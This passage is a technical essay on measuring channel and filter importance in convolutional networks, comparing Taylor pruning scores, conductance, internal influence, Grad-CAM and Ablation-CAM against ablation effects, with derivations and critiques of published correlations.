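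### Scoring a channel through a gate

Molchanov and colleagues define the importance of a part as the squared change in the training loss E when the part is set to zero:

I = (E − E with the part removed)²

Squaring the change ranks the parts in the same order as the absolute change in the 2016 oracle, but it exaggerates the relative differences between them. For example, changes of 0.1 and 0.01 become 0.01 and 0.0001.

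For a single weight w with gradient g and second derivative H, the two estimates of this importance are

first order: (g × w)²

second order: (g × w − ½ × H × w²)²

The second formula leaves out the second derivatives between pairs of weights. On ImageNet even this simplified version took too much memory, so the ImageNet results use only the first-order estimate.

To score a filter, one can add the products g × w over all its weights and square the sum, or square each product and then add. If a filter has two weights with products 3 and −3, the first method gives 0 and the second gives 18. Only the first method is a true first-order estimate of removing both weights together, because it lets their effects cancel.

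A gate makes this simpler. It is a multiplier z on a whole channel, fixed at 1 and never trained, like the gate that Mozer and Smolensky imagined in 1989. Setting z to 0 removes the channel, so the first-order estimate of the channel's importance is (∂E/∂z)². By the chain rule, ∂E/∂z is gradient × activation summed over all of the channel's positions. If the gate comes directly after a convolution, it has the same effect as multiplying the filter's weights and bias by z, and its gradient equals the sum of their products g × w. If it comes directly after batch normalization, it scales γ and β instead, and the score becomes

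(γ × ∂E/∂γ + β × ∂E/∂β)²

Training already computes both of these derivatives, so the score costs almost nothing extra.

The 2016 score also takes an absolute value for each image before averaging, whereas the new one averages the gradient over a mini-batch, squares the result and then averages the squares over mini-batches. Suppose a channel's gate gradient has mean m and variance v across images. Squaring the gradient for each image gives m² + v on average, while squaring the average over B independent images gives m² + v/B. With B = 256, the mini-batch size that Molchanov and colleagues used when pruning on ImageNet, the variance contributes little unless m is close to zero. This brings the score closer to the oracle, which also averages over images before squaring. In a fully converged network, where m is zero, only the variance term remains, and the score ranks channels much as the 2016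 score does.

### Agreement on ImageNet

Molchanov and colleagues measured the true importance of each filter by setting filters to zero one at a time and recording the change in loss on a few thousand ImageNet images. They tested the first two convolutions of every block in ResNet-101, as well as DenseNet-201 and VGG11-BN, an 11-layer relative of VGG-16 with batch normalization. The table gives Spearman correlations with this measured importance, called the oracle. The first number in each cell is the average within layers, and the second covers all layers together.

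| Score | ResNet-101 | VGG11-BN | DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate after normalization | 0.870 / 0.965 | 0.974 / 0.999 | 0.849 / 0.932 |
| Same gate, squared image by image | 0.817 / 0.944 | 0.800 / 0.982 | 0.898 / 0.944 |
| Products g × w, squared weight by weight | 0.740 / 0.874 | 0.627 / 0.983 | 0.836 / 0.817 |
| Weight magnitude | 0.651 / 0.587 | 0.603 / 0.812 | 0.737 / 0.300 |
| 2016 Taylor score | 0.586 / 0.287 | 0.581 / 0.968 | 0.699 / 0.472 |

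The gate score does best on ResNet-101 and VGG11-BN, and only its image-by-image variant does better on DenseNet-201. It needs no correction for differences in scale between layers. Its correlation of 0.965 with the oracle on ResNet-101 is probably close to the highest one could expect, because a second oracle that Molchanov and colleagues computed from test images had a correlation of 0.957 with the one from training images.

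Pearson correlations on ResNet-101 are also high, at 0.925 across layers and 0.877 within them. Molchanov and colleagues conclude that they can "almost exactly predict the change in loss for every neuron". This claim is too strong, because a Pearson correlation of 0.925 leaves about 14% of the variance unexplained and is unaffected by errors of scale. Squaring also gives a few very important channels even more influence on the coefficient. On VGG11-BN, the Spearman correlation across layers is 0.999 but the Pearson correlation is only 0.798, so the score ranks the channels almost perfectly but does not predict the sizes of their effects accurately.

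The 2016 score works about equally well within the layers of all three networks, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.70, so its failure on ResNet-101 is mainly in comparing channels from different layers. According to Molchanov and colleagues, the 2016 method of rescaling scores assumes that all layers are equally important and fails in networks with skip connections. A skip connection lets the signal bypass a block, so a block can contribute very little without harming the rest of the network. VGG11-BN has no skip connections. Its layers must also differ greatly in importance, because a score that orders channels only moderately well within layers (0.581) still reaches 0.968 overall. This network is an easy test, since even weight magnitude reaches 0.812 on it.

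Molchanov and colleagues also put gates on the skip connections, after the output of each block. With these gates included, the Spearman correlation on ResNet-101 fell only slightly, to 0.946, but the Pearson correlation fell to 0.806.

### Before or after normalization

The position of the gate mattered a great deal in ResNet-18, a smaller residual network trained on CIFAR-10. Each of its eight blocks applies normalization, a ReLU and a convolution, then repeats these three steps. For a filter in the first convolution, the gate can come before or after the second normalization layer. For a filter in the second convolution, the gate always came directly after the convolution.

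| Score (Spearman correlation with the oracle) | First convolution, gate after normalization | First convolution, gate before normalization | Second convolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 0.955 | 0.275 | 0.811 |
| Second order | 0.968 | 0.376 | 0.849 |
| *Optimal Brain Damage* | 0.855 | 0.350 | 0.707 |
| First order, squared image by image | 0.775 | 0.642 | 0.746 |

Molchanov and colleagues blame the normalization layer for the drop but do not explain how it causes it. A likely explanation follows from the formula for batch normalization, although they did not test it.

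Put a gate z in front of the normalization layer. The mean of the mini-batch becomes zμ and its variance z²σ², so the output is

y(z) = γ × z(x − μ) / √(z²σ² + ε) + β

Unless z is very small, ε has little effect and z cancels out, so halving the channel, for example, leaves the output practically unchanged. At z = 1, the output changes with z at only ε/(σ² + ε) times the rate it would if the gate came after the normalization (ignoring β). This ratio is about 0.00001 when σ² = 1 and ε = 0.00001. At z = 0, however, the output is β at every position of every image, so the channel carries no information.

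This is an extreme case of saturation. As z falls from 1, the variable part of the output stays almost constant and drops to half its size only when z reaches about 0.002. The curvature at z = 1 is also close to zero, which would explain why the second-order score fails as well. Integrated gradients would need very fine steps, because a sum over 50 evenly spaced values of z from 0.02 to 1 would capture only about 3% of the drop.

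*Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (2020) provides the general result behind this argument. Scaling all the weights that feed a normalized unit by the same factor does not change the normalized output, so the products of each weight and its gradient sum to zero. For a gate directly after a convolution, that sum is the gate's gradient, so the gradient is zero.

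Two other results in the table fit this explanation. The second convolution's scores agree well with the oracle, even though a normalization layer follows it at the start of the next block. That layer normalizes the sum of the convolution's output and the skip connection. Scaling only one part of the sum changes the sum's pattern, so normalization cannot undo the scaling. The image-by-image score also keeps a correlation of 0.642 when the gate is placed before normalization, because only the total over the mini-batch has to be zero. Two images may contribute 5 and −5, and squaring each contribution separately prevents them from cancelling.

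The argument depends on μ and σ² coming from the current mini-batch. With stored values, the output is a linear function of z, and the gradient is no longer forced towards zero. The same gate could therefore give a useful score when the network uses stored values and a nearly useless one when it uses mini-batch statistics.

The position of the gate and the choice of statistics also determine what replaces the removed channel. For example, if γ = 1, β = 0.5, μ = 2 and σ = 1, closing the gate before normalization leaves a constant 0.5 with mini-batch statistics and −1.5 with stored ones, while closing it after normalization leaves 0. The ReLU that follows turns −1.5 into 0 but keeps 0.5, so the removal with mini-batch statistics can affect the loss differently from the other two.

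Gates are still in use. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) proves that a gate-based Taylor score stays close to an ablation score if the network is approximately linear around its present state, but notes that the two are still different interventions. The linearity assumption can fail badly for a gate before batch normalization, because the function is almost perfectly linear near z = 1 but collapses near z = 0. Normalization also affects other uses of gradients. *SparseOpt* (2026) studied RigL, a training method that adds connections where gradients are large, and found that normalization influences which connections RigL adds by scaling the gradients.

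### Lower correlations in 2025

Two studies from 2025 compared Taylor scores with the measured effects of removal and found much weaker agreement. In *Optimal Brain Apoptosis*, Sun, Fang and colleagues (2025) silenced channels in the first convolution and the next three blocks of ResNet-32 and recorded the change in loss. The first-order Taylor score's Spearman correlation with this change, computed within layers, was 0.409 on CIFAR-10 and 0.292 on CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes). The correlations were 0.289 and 0.271 for weight magnitude, and 0.421 and 0.443 for their own method, which includes the second derivatives between weights in different layers.

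Across layers, the raw Taylor score was a poor predictor, with correlations of 0.080 and −0.157. Dividing each score by the largest in its layer raised them to 0.417 and 0.457. These low values are compatible with the gate results because Sun and colleagues computed their scores from weights and summed them over each channel. Molchanov and colleagues also got lower correlations from weights than from gates placed after batch normalization, though still 0.726 and 0.766 for the two convolutions in ResNet-18. The rest of the gap could come from differences in the networks or in how each group combined the weights.

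*Shannon observables* (2025) tested a small network with three hidden layers of equal size. It compared a Taylor score like the one from 2016 with the loss of test accuracy after silencing neurons one at a time, 50 in each layer. The correlations within the layers were 0.21, 0.20 and 0.30, and only the last was statistically significant. With all 150 neurons pooled, the correlation was −0.30. The score was slightly informative within each layer but tended to rank the layers in the wrong order.

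Neither study used gates after normalization on ImageNet, so the 0.965 still needs an independent replication.

### Ablation before and after retraining

Feng and colleagues also tested two residual networks, ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet, and again found almost no correlation between the loss right after deletion and the accuracy after retraining.

They also checked whether choosing the deletion with the lowest immediate loss was at least better than choosing at random. In VGG-19, 71.2% of the random deletions ended with higher accuracy than the chosen one, compared with 25.3% in ResNet-56 and 36.9% in ResNet-18. In the residual networks, then, the choice was better than a typical random one. But each percentage depends on a single chosen deletion, so it is weak evidence either way. In the small digit classifier, where they could try every combination, the correlation weakened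 as they made the images harder to classify or the network wider or deeper.

Feng and colleagues tested the Taylor score directly in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100. The total score of the deleted parameters had a correlation of 0.046 with final accuracy (p = 0.39), compared with −0.006 for weight magnitude (p = 0.91). Deleting important parameters should lower accuracy, so a useful score should give a negative correlation. Feng and colleagues therefore consider the result consistent with weight magnitude but not with the Taylor score. However, neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero, so the test gives no reason to prefer either score.

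Batch normalization may cause part of this poor correlation. Deleting many filters shifts the activations in later layers, but the normalization layers still use the means and variances stored for the full network. Li, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *EagleEye*, pruned MobileNet V1, a compact network, in many random ways and measured its accuracy on ImageNet before and after fine-tuning. With the old statistics, the Spearman correlation between the two accuracies was 0.025. They then recomputed only the means and variances from a small part of the training images, keeping all the weights fixed, which took seconds and raised the correlation to 0.850. Among networks pruned to half the original computation, the correlation rose from 0.127 to 0.803.

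However, Li and colleagues varied how many filters each layer lost, while Feng and colleagues removed half the filters from every pruned layer and varied which ones. The number of filters left in each layer may affect final accuracy more, and more predictably, than the choice of filters. If Feng and colleagues used the old batch normalization statistics, as is usual, repeating their experiment with recomputed statistics would show how much of the problem comes from normalization. They found that accuracy after only 10% of the retraining is highly correlated with final accuracy. Brief retraining updates both the statistics and the weights, so either update could explain this correlation.

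Recomputing the normalization statistics also changes what an ablation measures. With the stored statistics, the ablation measures how the existing network behaves without a channel, whereas recomputing them lets every later normalization layer adjust to the channel's removal first. Both measurements are legitimate, but a gradient taken with stored statistics can only estimate the first.

Retraining goes further, because it changes the weights. A filter can be essential to the present network even if the other filters can learn to replace it within a few epochs. In an extreme example from *Small LLMs* (2026), a language model had a perplexity of 24,686 on a standard text collection immediately after pruning (perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, and lower is better). After retraining, it performed about as well as models pruned to the same size by other methods. The perplexity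 correctly measured the damage immediately after pruning but was a poor guide to how well the model could perform after retraining. Ablation can therefore explain a network's present output even when it fails to predict the result of retraining.

The effect of ablating a channel can change even when nobody retrains the network, since each deletion changes what the remaining channels contribute. When Molchanov and colleagues pruned ResNet-18 without fine-tuning, scores computed once at the start did clearly worse than scores recomputed after every step. The pattern was the same in ResNet-101 with fine-tuning, where deleting 10,000 of the 20,096 channels at once gave an error rate of 25.3%, compared with 24.6% when they deleted them 100 at a time and updated the scores in between.

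## Which filters decide one image in GoogLeNet

Pruning scores average over many images because deleting a filter removes it for all of them. Gradient × activation can also help explain a single prediction. If a network labels a photograph "labrador retriever", the product for each channel, computed on that photograph alone, estimates how much the channel contributed to the labrador score.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) used the product this way in GoogLeNet, an Inception network like the one in the fireboat example, and called the result channel attribution. To make the numbers readable, the paper paired each channel with a synthetic image that activates it strongly. Many of these images resemble familiar things, such as floppy ears, dog snouts or fur. A reader can then see that a floppy-ear channel helped the network classify the photograph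 as a labrador, or compare the channels that favour two competing labels.

Olah and colleagues were cautious about such displays. A channel's total doesn't show where in the image the channel was active, and inspecting the many channels with slight effects would take hours. Some channels respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars. They also acknowledged that many attribution methods appear to be unreliable, and that when parts interact, an attribution can depend on the path used to measure it. They considered attribution between adjacent layers safe because the mapping is close to linear. For channels near the output, they relied on their experience that attributions were more consistent than those for pixels, and did not ablate the channels to check.

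### Conductance and internal influence

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, ablated filters in GoogLeNet. They compared the effects with four scores: activation, gradient × activation, internal influence, and their own new score, conductance.

Conductance extends integrated gradients from pixels to the inside of the network. By the chain rule, the derivative of the class score S with respect to a pixel xᵢ is a sum over all the neurons y in any one layer:

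∂S/∂xᵢ = Σ_y (∂S/∂y) × (∂y/∂xᵢ)

Each term is the part of the pixel's influence that passes through one neuron. Integrating that term along the path from the baseline x′ to the image x, and adding up the results for all the pixels, gives the neuron's conductance:

Cond_y(x) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂S/∂y) × (∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

The derivatives are evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′). A filter's conductance is the sum of the conductances at all positions in its channel.

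A simpler form comes from Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*. They showed that the sum over pixels collapses, so that conductance equals the gradient at the neuron times the change in its activation, added up over small steps along the path:

Cond_y(x) = ∫₀¹ (∂S/∂y) × (dy/dα) dα

Suppose the score is min(a + b, 1), where a and b are the activations of two filters, and both activations rise from 0 to 1 as a black image brightens into the photograph. The score reaches its maximum at half brightness. Until then, each filter has a gradient of 1 and its activation rises by 0.5. After that, the gradient is 0, so each filter's conductance is 0.5, and the two conductances add up to 1, the whole rise in the score. For the full photograph, gradient × activation is 0 for both filters. Ablating either filter alone also has no effect,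 because the other keeps the score at 1, but ablating both lowers the score by 1.

The conductances in any one layer add up to the difference in score between the image and the baseline. GoogLeNet has nine layers of the kind that Dhamdhere and colleagues studied, and each accounts for the whole difference. A ranking of filters across layers can therefore count the same contribution twice, once for a filter in an early layer and again for a later filter that depends on it.

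Internal influence comes from Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*. They average the gradient at a neuron over any set of inputs that the user wants to explain, such as one photograph or all images of cats. Dhamdhere and colleagues tested the version that averages along the path from the baseline:

IntInf_y(x) = ∫₀¹ (∂S/∂y) dα

Unlike conductance, internal influence leaves out the change in the neuron's activation. If a neuron computes y = −x and the score equals y, then raising x from 0 to 1 lowers the score by 1. The neuron's conductance is −1, but its internal influence is +1. A filter whose activation stays at zero along the path has zero conductance, yet its internal influence can be high if the score is very sensitive to its activation.

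Dhamdhere and colleagues objected to gradient × activation because it fails in saturated regions and overshoots near thresholds. (Their example of overshooting puts the input just below a ReLU's threshold, where the gradient is actually zero. The error occurs just above it, as in example (c).)

### Ablating one filter at a time

For each of 100 ImageNet validation images, Dhamdhere and colleagues took the ten filters, out of 5,484, with the highest conductance. They ablated each one separately by setting its bias to minus infinity, which makes its ReLU output zero at every position, and recorded the drop in the top label's pre-softmax score. They then repeated the process using the other attribution scores in place of conductance.

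They ran a similar test on a small network that classifies the sentiment of reviews and has a single convolutional layer with 256 filters. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each score and the ablation effects.

| Score | GoogLeNet | Sentiment network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

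Gradient × activation predicts the effects of ablation best in both networks. Dhamdhere and colleagues had expected this and warn that ablating filters one by one is "pretty much like computing a discrete gradient". Ablation changes one filter's activation and leaves the others in its layer unchanged, and gradient × activation uses the slope at the start of that change. Conductance uses slopes from darkened versions of the photograph, on which every filter's activation differs from its value on the original.

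They therefore call the high correlation an artifact. That is fair if single ablations are meant to test importance in some broader sense. But gradient × activation is the better predictor of what removing one filter would do.

The choice of baseline probably also helps gradient × activation, although Dhamdhere and colleagues do not discuss this. Their ablation sets a filter to zero, which is also the method's implicit baseline. Conductance starts from the filter's activation on a baseline image, which could be black, and that activation need not be zero. If a filter has an activation of 2 on the black image, on the photograph and everywhere in between, its conductance is zero, but setting the filter to zero can still change the score.

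The correlation of 0.99 in the sentiment network is less impressive than it looks, because only a layer of ten neurons lies between the filters and the score, which leaves few kinks for an ablation to cross. Internal influence has a negative correlation in this network because it omits the values of the word vectors, which are mostly negative.

### What selecting the top ten does to a correlation

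The GoogLeNet correlations cover only filters that already had a high score, and such selection can change a correlation considerably. In research on hiring and education, this is called range restriction, and Le and Schmidt (2006) describe it as a source of serious inaccuracies there. A company that hires only applicants with high test scores can compare those scores with job performance only among the people it hired. Their scores are all similar, so the test appears to predict performance less well than it would among all applicants.

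The standard correction, as RDocumentation's *rangeCorrection* gives it, relates the correlation R among all cases to the correlation r among the selected ones. Solved for r, it is

r = R × u / √(1 − R² + R² × u²)

where u is the standard deviation of the score among the selected cases divided by its standard deviation among all cases. If scores followed a normal distribution, the ten highest out of 5,484 would have roughly a quarter of the full spread. With u = 0.25, a correlation of 0.9 among all filters would fall to 0.46 among the top ten.

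In GoogLeNet, however, selection may well have raised the correlation. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that 5 to 10 filters account for the classification of a typical image, so the distribution of scores probably has a long upper tail. In an extreme case, where ten filters have scores from 1 to 10 and all the others have zero, the spread among the top ten is about eleven times the spread among all filters, and the same formula predicts a higher correlation after selection. But the formula assumes a linear relation with errors of equal size throughout, which is doubtful for a network. Without the scores of the remaining filters, nobody can tell whether 0.79 is higher or lower than the correlation for the whole network.

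Comparing the scores raises a related problem, because Dhamdhere and colleagues do not specify whether each score had its own top ten. If it did, the four correlations are for different filters. If they used the conductance top ten throughout, selection changed the spread of conductance more than that of the other scores. For example, if selection cuts the spread of conductance to a quarter, a second score with a correlation of 0.8 with conductance keeps 63% of its spread, according to a formula in *Indirect Selection*, a chapter of an online statistics book.

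Selection probably doesn't explain all of the advantage of gradient × activation over conductance, because gradient × activation also did better in the sentiment network, where Dhamdhere and colleagues mention no selection. But choosing only top filters hides two kinds of error. If a score misses an important filter, that filter never enters the comparison, so the miss isn't counted. Filters that lower the label's score are also unlikely to appear, so the GoogLeNet test is little help in judging whether a score gets their sign right.

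### Ablating several filters together

Dhamdhere and colleagues next counted how many high-conductance filters they had to ablate together before the network changed its prediction. The average was 3.7 and the maximum was 16, with 3 of the 100 images needing more than ten. When they instead ablated the ten filters with the highest internal influence, the prediction changed for only 5 of the 100 images.

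This difference is much larger than one would expect from the correlations of 0.79 and 0.487. It may be because some of the filters with the highest internal influence are barely active on the photograph, so setting them to zero hardly changes anything.

The experiment did not include gradient × activation, which had predicted single ablations best, so it gives no reason to prefer conductance to that score. It also did not compare the chosen filters with random ones. Whether the prediction changes is an imprecise measure of damage because it depends on how close the runner-up was. A small drop in score may be enough to change the prediction from one dog breed to a similar one. Leino and colleagues suggest a score better suited to this case, which uses the gradient of the difference between two class scores, such as "sports car" minus "convertible".

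Leino and colleagues had obtained better results with internal influence in VGG-16, though they used a fully connected layer and didn't average along a path from black. They kept the units with the most positive and most negative influence on a class, fewer than a quarter of the layer's 4,096, and set the rest to zero. This raised the share of chainsaw images that the network recognized from 14% to 71%. Choosing units by activation raised it only to 21%. They picked the number of units that gave the best result, which inflates both figures. Still, they could evidently use the score to find units that push the network towards a class.

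Shrikumar and colleagues compared conductance with a gradient score on groups of neurons in a network for handwritten digits. In each convolutional layer, they took the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from those on a black image and set them all to their black-image values at once. They then compared the change in output with the sum of the neurons' scores. The gradient score multiplied each gradient by the neuron's difference from its black-image value, so this test avoids the mismatch in the GoogLeNet experiment.

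The mean absolute error in the first layer was 457.9 for conductance and 457.3 for the gradient score. In the second layer, the errors were 255.5 and 255.3. Averaging gradients along a path, as conductance does, therefore did not improve the prediction for groups here. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalizing from this result, because the gradient score can fail when a network saturates. DeepLIFT, which passes differences from the baseline back through the network, had lower errors with its default settings, at 422.2 and 145.7.

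The effect of ablating much larger groups is even harder to predict. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, ablated random sets of 5% of the 22,720 filters in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For each image they measured the margin between the correct class and its strongest rival, and tested whether the sum of the filters' scores predicted it. Conductance and internal influence correlated poorly with the measured margins. The best existing score was the exact effect of ablating each filter alone, which reached a correlation of only 0.34. A first-order gradient estimate of these single-filter effects did worse.

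Shah and colleagues got a correlation of 0.65 by fitting the scores to ablation results. They ablated 100,000 random sets of filters, recorded the margin each time, and used linear regression to find the filter scores that best predicted it. A filter's fitted score is therefore its average effect when many other filters are also missing, whereas ablating the filter alone measures its effect in an otherwise intact network.

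These results are consistent with the 3.7 ablations in GoogLeNet. A random 5% of the filters includes none of an image's ten most important filters about 60% of the time, so the outcome depends mostly on the combined effect of many minor filters. A score could therefore identify the top ten perfectly and still fail this test. When Shah and colleagues chose filters deliberately, a few were again enough to decide an image's label. Ablating three filters corrected the ResNet-50's label for a photograph of a ballpoint pen, which it had labelled "keyboard".

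### Filters as features of a class

Dhamdhere and colleagues also tested the scores without ablating anything. They chose four sets of five ImageNet labels, for instance five kinds of water vessel, and added up each filter's scores over about 30 training images per label. They trained a simple linear classifier to distinguish the five labels using only the highest-scoring filters. The table gives its accuracy in percent over all four sets, where guessing would give about 20%.

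| Score used to choose filters | 5 filters | 10 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 68.85 | 81.58 | 87.79 |
| Gradient × activation | 56.94 | 76.01 | 84.39 |
| Internal influence | 48.50 | 62.23 | 72.50 |
| Activation | 46.52 | 48.51 | 60.45 |

Conductance does best here, possibly because of its baseline. A filter that is active on every image, including a black one, can have a large activation and a large gradient × activation, but it does not help to tell a canoe from a liner. Such a filter gets a low conductance score because its activation hardly changes along the path from the baseline to the image.

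The test sets were small. The published accuracies for water vessels are all multiples of 1/82, which suggests a test set of 82 images. If the other sets were of similar size, the 12-point lead over gradient × activation with five filters is probably real, but the 3-point lead with twenty could be chance. The task also measures whether a filter carries information about the label, which a new classifier can use even if GoogLeNet makes little use of it.

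The conference version of *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2019) reports the same feature-selection accuracies but leaves out the ablation study, so the correlations and the counts of changed predictions appear only in the 2018 preprint. The conference version adds a feature-selection test on a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need. With five filters, conductance reached 86.58% and internal influence 80.58%. Gradient × activation, which best predicted single ablations in GoogLeNet, came third with 73.16%.

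### Matching the score to the question

These tests disagree partly because the scores measure different things. Gradient × activation is the best of the four scores for estimating how much the label's score would drop without one particular filter, and it needs only one backward pass. Conductance divides the whole rise in the label's score from a black image to the photograph among the filters of a layer. In the example with min(a + b, 1), it correctly gives each filter half the credit, although removing either one alone would not change the score.

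Internal influence measures how strongly the score would respond if a filter became more active. It can help find filters that could push the network towards a label, including filters that contributed nothing to the current label. Activation shows only that a filter responded to the image. Predicting the effect of removing many filters together requires measurements on sets of filters, as in the regression by Shah and colleagues.

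Saying that a floppy-ear channel helped the network recognize a labrador could mean that the labrador score would be lower without the channel, or that part of the score came through it. The first is easy to check for a single photograph, because ablating the ten highest-ranked channels one by one takes only ten more runs of the network.

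## Heatmaps weighted by gradients or by removal: Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM

A channel is a grid whose positions roughly match positions in the image, so it can show where the network found a floppy ear, which the channel's total score can't. Some methods draw a heatmap over the image by adding up the channels of one layer, each weighted by its importance to a class. Grad-CAM takes these weights from gradients. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) calls it the most popular method designed for convolutional networks. Ablation-CAM instead removes each channel and takes its weight from the drop in the class score. Comparing the two methods tests whether gradients can stand in for ablation, and for one common type of network the answer can be proved.

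### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the last convolutional layer, because its channels respond to whole parts of objects and still keep their positions. In VGG-16 this layer has 512 channels of 14 by 14 positions. To explain the label "tiger cat", a program takes these steps:

1. It computes the gradient of the tiger cat score S, before softmax, at every position of every channel in the layer.
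2. It averages the gradient over the Z positions of each channel k, which gives the channel's weight αₖ.
3. It multiplies each channel Aₖ by its weight and adds up the channels, position by position.
4. It sets all negative values to zero.
5. It enlarges the 14 by 14 grid to the size of the image by interpolation.

In symbols, the weight and the heatmap before enlargement are

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

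heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ)

Selvaraju and colleagues set negative values in the heatmap to zero because these probably belong to other objects in the image. When they used the heatmaps to locate the labelled object in ImageNet photographs, the error was 59.65% with this step and 74.98% without it. Replacing the gradients with their absolute values lowered the error slightly further, to 58.19%, even though this treats evidence against the class as evidence for it. Accurate localization is therefore weak evidence that a heatmap predicts the effect of ablation.

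The maps can still help find faults. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, and the heatmaps suggested that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They tested this explanation by adding female doctors and male nurses to the training set while keeping the number of images the same. Accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

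### Taking the weights from removal

Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, responded to criticism of gradient-based heatmaps by replacing the weights. Their weight for channel k is

wₖ = (S − Sₖ) / S

where S is the class score for the intact network and Sₖ is the score with every activation in channel k set to zero. A weight of 0.1 means that the class loses a tenth of its score without the channel. The weighted sum and the cut at zero are the same as in Grad-CAM.

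All the channels share the divisor S, so rescaling the finished map to a fixed range cancels it, unless the class score is negative. Dividing by a negative score reverses every sign, so the map would highlight the evidence against the class. A negative score is unlikely for the network's top label but possible for a label with a low predicted probability.

Grad-CAM needs one run of the network and part of a backward pass. Ablation-CAM needs an extra run for every channel, which *Axiom-based Grad-CAM* (2020) puts at hundreds per image. For the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the number is 512. These runs can be partial, because removing a channel there leaves all the convolutions unchanged, and a program has to recompute only the fully connected layers. The 512 partial runs take about as many multiplications as four full ones.

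### Why the two must agree in ResNet-50

ResNet-50 ends in global average pooling, which replaces each channel with its mean activation āₖ, followed by a single linear layer. GoogLeNet and DenseNet have the same ending. If vₖ is the weight that connects channel k to the class and b is a bias, the class score is

S = Σₖ vₖ × āₖ + b

Setting channel k to zero removes one term from this sum, so the ablation effect is

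S − Sₖ = vₖ × āₖ

Each of the channel's Z activations contributes 1/Z of its value to the mean, so the gradient at every position is vₖ/Z. Summing gradient × activation over the positions gives

Σᵢⱼ (vₖ/Z) × Aₖ(i, j) = vₖ × āₖ

which is exactly the ablation effect. The remainder from the Taylor expansion is zero however strongly the channel is active, since no ReLU or maximum lies between the channel and the score.

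Suppose two channels have class weights of 2 and 1 and mean activations of 0.5 and 3, and b = 0. The score is 4. Removing the first channel lowers it by 2 × 0.5 = 1, and removing the second lowers it by 1 × 3 = 3. Grad-CAM's weights are 2/Z and 1/Z, which rank the channels in the opposite order. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the weight as the importance of a channel, but anyone who used it to find the channel with the larger ablation effect would choose the first, which has the smaller one. The heatmap doesn't have this problem because Grad-CAM multiplies each weight by the channel's activations, so the two channels contribute 1 and 3 to the map when summed over all positions.

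Ablation-CAM gives the same two channels weights of 1/4 and 3/4, which ranks them correctly. It then multiplies these weights by the activations, which the ablation effects already include. This gives the strongly active channel too much influence, so the two contributions to the map have a ratio of 1 to 18 instead of 1 to 3.

Dividing each drop by the channel's total activation, instead of by S, corrects this. The weights become 1/(0.5Z) = 2/Z and 3/(3Z) = 1/Z, the same as Grad-CAM's. *Axiom-based Grad-CAM* reports this equivalence for networks with global average pooling and notes that the original Ablation-CAM divides by the score. It also proposes a condition called sensitivity, which requires a channel's weighted activations to add up to the drop in score when that channel is removed. In ResNet-50, Grad-CAM meets this condition exactly, but the original Ablation-CAM generally does not,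 even though only Ablation-CAM measures the drop.

Because the end of the network is linear, the effects of several removals add up. In the example, removing both channels lowers the score by 1 + 3 = 4, without the interactions that make predictions for groups of filters unreliable elsewhere in a network. The effects of removing positions also add up. Before negative values are set to zero, Grad-CAM's value at a position is how much the score would fall if every channel were set to zero there. This all applies only to the last convolutional layer and to the score before softmax.

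An older method, class activation mapping (CAM), works only in networks of this type and uses vₖ as the weight. Selvaraju and colleagues proved that Grad-CAM gives the same weights in these networks, apart from the constant factor 1/Z.

### What fully connected layers change

VGG-16 has no global average pooling. Its last channels pass through max pooling into three fully connected layers, and the first has a separate weight for every position. Averaging the gradient over positions can then mislead, even if the network has only one such layer and is otherwise linear.

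Grad-CAM can highlight a position that counts against the class. For example, a channel might have two positions whose weights for the class are 3 and −1 and whose activations are 0 and 4. The channel contributes 3 × 0 − 1 × 4 = −4 to the score, so removing it raises the score by 4. But the average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM gives the second position a value of +4. Multiplying gradient by activation at each position before summing gives 0 and −4, which are the correct contributions.

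Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed this change. They proved that in a network with a single fully connected layer, their map, HiResCAM, shows the terms that add up to the class score, apart from the bias. They also trained versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without global average pooling, and Grad-CAM's maps differed from these terms for all 20 object classes they tested.

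Yet Grad-CAM's maps fitted the objects' outlines slightly better, with an overlap of 31.8% against 29.1% in the ResNet and 29.4% against 28.9% in the DenseNet. Draelos and Carin warn against using overlap to judge an explanation, since a network may recognize a train by its tracks. In two chest scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the body wall and the heart for findings in the lungs, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. A doctor could have concluded from the Grad-CAM maps that the network was using the wrong organ.

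Their guarantee covers positions in the last layer's grid. They sometimes describe these as locations in the image, which isn't quite right because each activation in that layer depends on a wide patch of pixels.

Ablation-CAM also gives every position in a channel the same weight. If both activations in the example are 4, the contributions are 12 and −4. Removing the whole channel lowers the score by 8, so the channel gets a positive weight and both positions appear equally important. Measuring the effect of removal more accurately doesn't help, because the measurement is for the whole channel.

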